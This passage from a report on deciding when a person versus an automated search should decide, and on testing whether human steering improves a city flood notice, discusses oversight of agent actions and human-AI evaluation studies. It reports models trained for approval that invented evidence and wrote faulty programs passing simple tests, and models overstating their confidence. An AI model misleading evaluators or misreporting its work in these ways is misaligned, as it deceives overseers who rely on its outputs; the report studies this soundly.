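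Some choices also depend on values. A model can estimate how many families will leave unnecessarily if the notice is more urgent, but it can't decide how many unnecessary departures are acceptable to get one more family out in time. Residents can hold elected officials to account for that decision. The officials need to make it only once, before the run, so it takes little of their time.

Rare, severe errors are a reason both to ask a person and to leave decisions automatic. An engineer may know that a drain on Mill Lane is blocked this week, which no map or record shows, and could stop a disaster that every automated check would miss. But people who see hundreds of harmless prompts are bad at noticing the dangerous one. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take about four irreversible actions in every 500, and an official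 could study those four carefully if the system identified them correctly.

Automation is faster than asking a person, especially when nobody is available. A question that arrives on Friday evening may stop the work until Monday. Automation is also more consistent. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. But a check that misses something once will probably miss it every time, so someone should read a small sample of what it allows.

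Anthropic argues in its February study that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment supports the conclusion for routine commands, though not for every decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In practice, people already make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model that read the transcripts attributed to users about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. This doesn't prove that such a division works best.

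The same study suggests why the split should depend on the person's knowledge. Sessions with apparent novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. The difference remained when the researchers compared similar kinds of work. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than the user's profession, so the flood engineer may be better to ask than the city's software team.

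For the flood notice, whether to ask a person depends first on whether the city can undo the decision. If the city can undo it easily, the system should usually act and let the official correct it at the next check-in, with EvoMaestro's Auto mode running until then. If the city can't undo it, automated checks should remove the obvious faults, and the decision should then wait for a person with the time and knowledge to judge it. In cases between these extremes, whether to ask depends on how much the person's answer would improve the decision.

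| Decision | Can the city undo it? | Stakes | Does a person know something the system lacks? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which draft to expand next | Yes, at once | A few minutes of computing | Rarely | The search |
| Whether the notice fits on a page and gives the right number | Yes, until it goes out | High for the number | No, if the brief is correct | A program |
| Whether to develop A or B when the model is unsure | Yes, but 30 minutes are lost | Low | Often | The system asks if the answer saves more than it costs |
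| Whether to drop a direction, such as advice for people without cars | Yes, if the search keeps a record | Medium | Often | The search, and the official reviews it at the next check-in |
| Whether to open web pages or edit files in a saved workspace | Yes, from the saved copy | Low | Rarely | The agent, under an automated check |
| Who the readers are, and whether unnecessary departures or late ones are worse | Only by repeating much of the work | High | Yes | The official, before the run |
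| Whether a street is safe | Not once residents rely on it | Very high | Sometimes, such as a blocked drain | A program checks the map, then the flood engineer decides |
| Whether to change the city's live website | Partly, since people may already have read it | High | Sometimes | An automated check first, then an official |
| Whether to text 8,000 households | No | Very high | Yes, including the latest conditions | A named official, after reading the final notice |

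## Testing whether human input improved the result

People at the city may spend days answering questions, comparing drafts and redirecting the search before a named official approves the flood notice. An unsteered search would also have improved over those days, so their input may not have made the notice better, even though they will probably feel that it did. Nobody has seen the notice an unsteered search would have produced. To find out whether the input helped, the city has to decide what to compare, and then compare results with and without it.

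### Four outcomes that can come apart

| Outcome | How to measure it | On the flood notice | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | Ask the person who steered | The official rates their control at 6 out of 7 | Whether the clicks changed anything |
| Understanding the search | Ask questions with a known answer | The official can name the directions the search dropped | Whether the official made good use of that knowledge |
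| Agreement with stated wishes | Check the result against the written criteria | The notice meets all five criteria | Whether the criteria were the right ones |
| Quality of the result | Have other people use it | Residents know within a minute what to do tonight | Whether steering made the difference |

Studies of steering often ask users about control or understanding without checking whether the results were better, as in Pang and colleagues' study of Hippo and Liang and colleagues' study of EvoMaestro. The decision-tree experiment did measure agreement with stated wishes, but the gain was about five times as large in the model judge's ratings as in the human judges' ratings. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) made a similar distinction early on, measuring users' own experience separately from outsiders' ratings of the output.

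People can feel in control even when their input has no effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which buttons that only appeared to regulate social media content increased people's feeling of control and their trust in the system. Belief can also change how well people work. Participants in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when they were told it would perform poorly. An official who believes in the steering tool may therefore try harder and write a better notice even if the tool does nothing.

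### A fair comparison

The city could take 20 or more briefs, such as a heatwave warning or a burst water main, and produce a notice for each in four ways:

| Version | What happens | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steered search | An official steers as usual | |
| Search alone | The same model works from the same aim and first drafts, with the same computing budget | More computation would have brought the same gain |
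| Person alone | An official spends the same time writing without the search | The official could have written an equally good notice |
| Arbitrary choices | A program intervenes as often and at the same points, but picks drafts at random | Any intervention would have helped, for instance by adding variety |

The computing budget has to include the summaries and merged drafts that only the steered version needs. A stricter test would also give the unsteered search as much extra computation as the official's wages could buy.

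If the official rewrote the aim during the run, the city should add an unsteered run that starts with the final aim. If that run produces an equally good notice, the official's main contribution was the better aim, and the city can reuse that aim without repeating the clicks.

The same rule should pick the final draft in every version of the search. As in the earlier bell-curve example, a person who only picks the winner from the top ten drafts can improve the result without steering the search. If a person makes the final choice only in the steered version, that gain will look like an effect of steering.

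Residents who had no part in the steering should then compare the notices in random order, without knowing which version produced each one. The official who steered the search has read dozens of similar drafts and can no longer judge how the notice looks to someone reading it for the first time.

Random clicks are easy to program as a control. For written comments, the control could reuse comments that an official made on a different brief. *Pando* (2026) shows why a control is needed. It records 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. None pointed the agent to any of its nine breakthroughs, but after nearly four hours, a suggestion to try radical approaches got it to stop making only small changes. A program could have sent the same message whenever progress stalled, so without a control run we can't tell whether human judgement added anything.

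*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It tested a research agent with seven levels of human input on the same 10 topics and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance. The table shows four of the levels.

| Human input | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
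| At three checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| At six important decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The paper reports acceptance rates of 87.5% for input at important decisions and 50% for input at every stage, but those rates leave out topics with no valid paper. Over all ten topics, 7 papers were accepted with input at important decisions and 5 with input at every stage, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's text also gives intervention counts of 19 and 29, while its table gives 6 and 23.

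A separate experiment in the same paper shows how much equal computation matters. Running the fully automatic version three times on each topic and keeping the best result raised its mean score from 4.03 to 5.62. This closed about half of the gap to the best steered version, although keeping the best of three scores also favours lucky ones.

Steering may help most when a run has failed without anyone noticing. On one topic, the automatic agent compared eight methods and got identical results for all of them, but still wrote a complete paper. The human input was an instruction to check whether the methods gave different results. *PaperClaw* (2026) also concludes that steering mainly improves the weakest runs, but it has little evidence for this. A steered paper and an automatic paper on different topics both scored 7.0, while one stalled automatic run scored 3.0.

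### What people and AI achieve together

Research on other kinds of collaboration shows why the city should test the search and the person separately. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

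Later papers added qualifications. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022–23, and that combining people with AI tended to worsen decisions but improve content creation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises the relative ability of the person and the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54).

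*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same team's earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was the same: human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

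Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but the city needs to know whether people improved on what the AI did alone, and those results can't show that. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The hypothesis fits the flood notice, where the engineer knows about the blocked drain and the search can produce hundreds of wordings.

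### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose raters compare 100 independent pairs and prefer the steered notice in 60 of them. The 95% interval for the true share is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of pairs. This gives 0.60 ± 0.096, or about 50% to 70%. The true preference could be strong or almost nonexistent, so the evidence is weak. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

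| Independent pairs | Interval if raters prefer the steered notice in 60% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

The pairs also have to be independent. If 100 residents compare the same two notices, their answers can show that one notice is better, but not that steering usually helps. Twenty pairs with five residents each are better, though residents who read the same pair will tend to agree. If their answers have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 ratings carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 46% to 74%. Adding briefs therefore helps more than adding residents.

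The test also needs more than one official, because a steering tool that works well for one may do little for another. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people who had used the same assistant on the same document topic. In 41.9% of these pairs, the two people's ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten. In 35.3% of the mathematics tutoring pairs, only one person reached the right answer.

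### Judging a tree of possible outputs

Each notice in such a test is one of many that the model could have written. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A search tree, by contrast, contains only the candidates that a search has developed.

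*InFerActive* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for judging this tree instead of separate samples. The system shows the most probable branches, merges tokens into phrases where there are no visible alternatives, and generates more text from any node on request. When the user marks a node good or bad, everything below it gets the same mark. A panel shows how much of the total probability the user has judged.

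Suppose 12% of the model's notices would open with "There is no need to worry". An official could reject them all with one click, instead of finding about a dozen among 100 samples. This could help most with rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1% of notices will be missing from 100 samples 37% of the time, but an official could find it in the tree by opening the right branch. Approving a branch early is risky, though, because a notice that opens well can still call Mill Lane safe in its last sentence, so the official should approve only complete notices.

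In simulated trees, covering more than 80% of the probability took over 20 times as many random samples as the tree had endings to read. The saving in reading time would be smaller, because a program could group the many samples that would be exact repeats.

In the user study, 12 participants used both InFerActive and a plain version of the same tree, without the merged phrases and improved layout. In one task, they had five minutes to estimate how often a model's answer would be acceptable. With InFerActive, 11 of the 12 finished, compared with 7 with the plain tree, and their estimates were significantly more accurate. In another task, they found significantly more kinds of unsafe answers with InFerActive. These results show that the display makes a tree easier to use. Hwangbo and colleagues compared trees with samples only by computation, so the study doesn't show whether people judge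 a model better from a tree than from samples.

The answers were also only two sentences long, and each tree had between 38 and 151 endings. A 300-word notice has far too many possible endings to read. The city could still use the method on an opening sentence to see whether an official's comment reduces the chance of false reassurance from, say, 12% to 2%, but it would need a model whose token probabilities are available.

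### What simulated users can and cannot show

A test with 20 briefs and several officials takes weeks of people's time. Simulated users, like LILO's decision makers, take far less time and allow comparisons that would exhaust a person, such as repeating the same run with 5%, 10% and 20% of the answers reversed.

Dou and colleagues provide the best evidence for using simulated users. They spent about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. GPT-4o then played the people, and a model rated the assistants from the simulated conversations. Giving GPT-4o a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing style raised the correlation between these ratings and people's own from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. However, the profiles came from the same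 conversations that GPT-4o was imitating, so the method needed real people first. The correlations are also based on averages over groups of conversations, so they are weaker evidence about any single user.

Two validation studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing customers served by the same AI agent across 165 service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated users.

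The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave more details at once than people did and objected less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Instructions to behave more like the real participants lowered one model's overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

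A simulated official would probably have similar faults, which could make a steering method look better than it is.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. A steering method that gains five points with one simulator might therefore gain nothing with another.

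They also compared simulated customers with people from four countries. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with US participants, while on tasks where it always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Chance probably exaggerates both gaps, since the researchers sorted the tasks by five simulated runs each. The differences between groups of people are harder to attribute to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7.

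A simulated resident could therefore approve a notice that some real residents would misunderstand. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) argues for comparing the whole range of real and simulated behaviour. This matters here because a simulator can match the average resident and still never make the mistakes some residents make, such as misreading a deadline.

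Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The city could use a simulated official to check that clicks change the search as intended and to drop the worst steering methods. Real officials and residents would then test the best two. The city should trust the simulation's ranking only if their results match it.

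### Signs that human judgement has gone wrong

Even real people can give misleading answers, both when they steer and when they rate the result.

| Failure | Sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent judgements | The official reverses earlier choices, or defends a draft they rejected | Repeat one pair in ten, in the opposite order |
| Preferences formed by the first options seen | Officials who start from different drafts end up preferring different kinds of notice | Give each official a different first batch, chosen at random |
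| Persuasive but wrong answers | Approval rises but the number of correct facts does not | Check facts separately, with no time limit |
| Undue trust in the system | The official approves errors that they would catch without the system | Plant errors in a rehearsal where nothing can go out |

**Inconsistent judgements.** Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, 20 times each. In four of these trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an answer that connects Lucifer with the planet Venus. The other answer says that Lucifer is a planet, and after the swap this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

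A missed swap means that a plausible written reason is poor evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't prove that the person had no preference, since the page showed only one answer and some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Models aren't a safe replacement for people, since most of the ones Wu tested changed their answer in over 90% of cases when a user pressed them to reconsider.

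These errors can be hard to detect in a preference model. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When half the labels were reversed, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking at random, but the scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, as they do when a search over-optimises a proxy.

Wu also cites research suggesting that people construct preferences while answering rather than recall them. In one earlier experiment, researchers secretly swapped people's choices between faces, and those people carried the false preference into later choices. Early clicks on stories could therefore change the official's taste as well as narrow the search. If officials end with whichever format they started with, stories or tables, the search has mostly returned what it first showed them.

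Training a model to win human approval can make its wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models before and after training that rewarded answers people would be likely to approve. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' outputs, although correctness barely improved. With one version of the training, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers about texts, up from 41.0% before training.

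The trained models had learned to choose or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. These models are old, and the evaluators had little time. But officials are also short of time, and a search that keeps what they approve could select for the same faults without any training. If approval rises from 60% to 80% over a run, someone should check whether the share of notices with correct streets and times has risen too.

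**Undue trust.** *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an experiment where radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. To measure undue trust, the city could put one wrong street in some of the notices and give the notices to two groups of officials, telling only one group that the system has already checked the map. If the group that was told this misses more of the errors, it is trusting the system too much.

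### Checking what a model reports about its own search

Officials also have to decide how far to trust the confidence and explanations that a model attaches to its proposals. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) tested both using Contexto, a game in which players guess a hidden word. The game ranks each guess by how similarly it is used to the hidden word, which has rank 1, so the researchers had an exact result for nearly every proposal, including the failures.

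In the main experiment, a model wrote the new candidates for an evolutionary search. Each candidate consisted of a category and three words. The model also stated the chance that its candidate would reach the top 100, and explained its choice. The last column gives the chance that a successful candidate had higher stated confidence than an unsuccessful one, so 50% would mean the confidence was useless for ranking.

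| Model | Mean stated chance of success | Actual success | Success had higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 66% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 72% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 63% |

The models overstated their chances by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. When the hidden word was "fever", one model gave its proposal an 80% chance of reaching the top 100, but its best word ranked 5,053rd. The order of the confidence values was still somewhat informative. Gemma ranked its proposals best, although its stated chances were the least accurate.

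The explanations had no detectable effect on later proposals. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 steps in which the model's input normally included the parent candidate's explanation. They replaced it with an unrelated explanation, with filler or with nothing. The proposed words ranked about as well without the original explanation. The results rule out a benefit of more than about 250 ranks, which is small in a vocabulary of nearly 80,000 words but could matter to a search already close to the answer. The experiment didn't test whether explanations help a human reader.

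The researchers also ran the search with random selection, much like the arbitrary choices in the city's test. For one hidden word, normal selection, which keeps the best candidates, succeeded in all five runs and random selection in one, but neither made the reports detectably more accurate. A search can therefore find better notices without its descriptions of them becoming more reliable.

These were small models in a word game, and larger ones may judge their own work better. The city can test its model by having it estimate something verifiable, such as each draft's chance of passing the program's check of streets and telephone numbers. If the estimates for 50 drafts average 80% and only 20 drafts pass, the official should not take the percentages literally. The official can still use them to decide what to read first if drafts with higher percentages pass more often.
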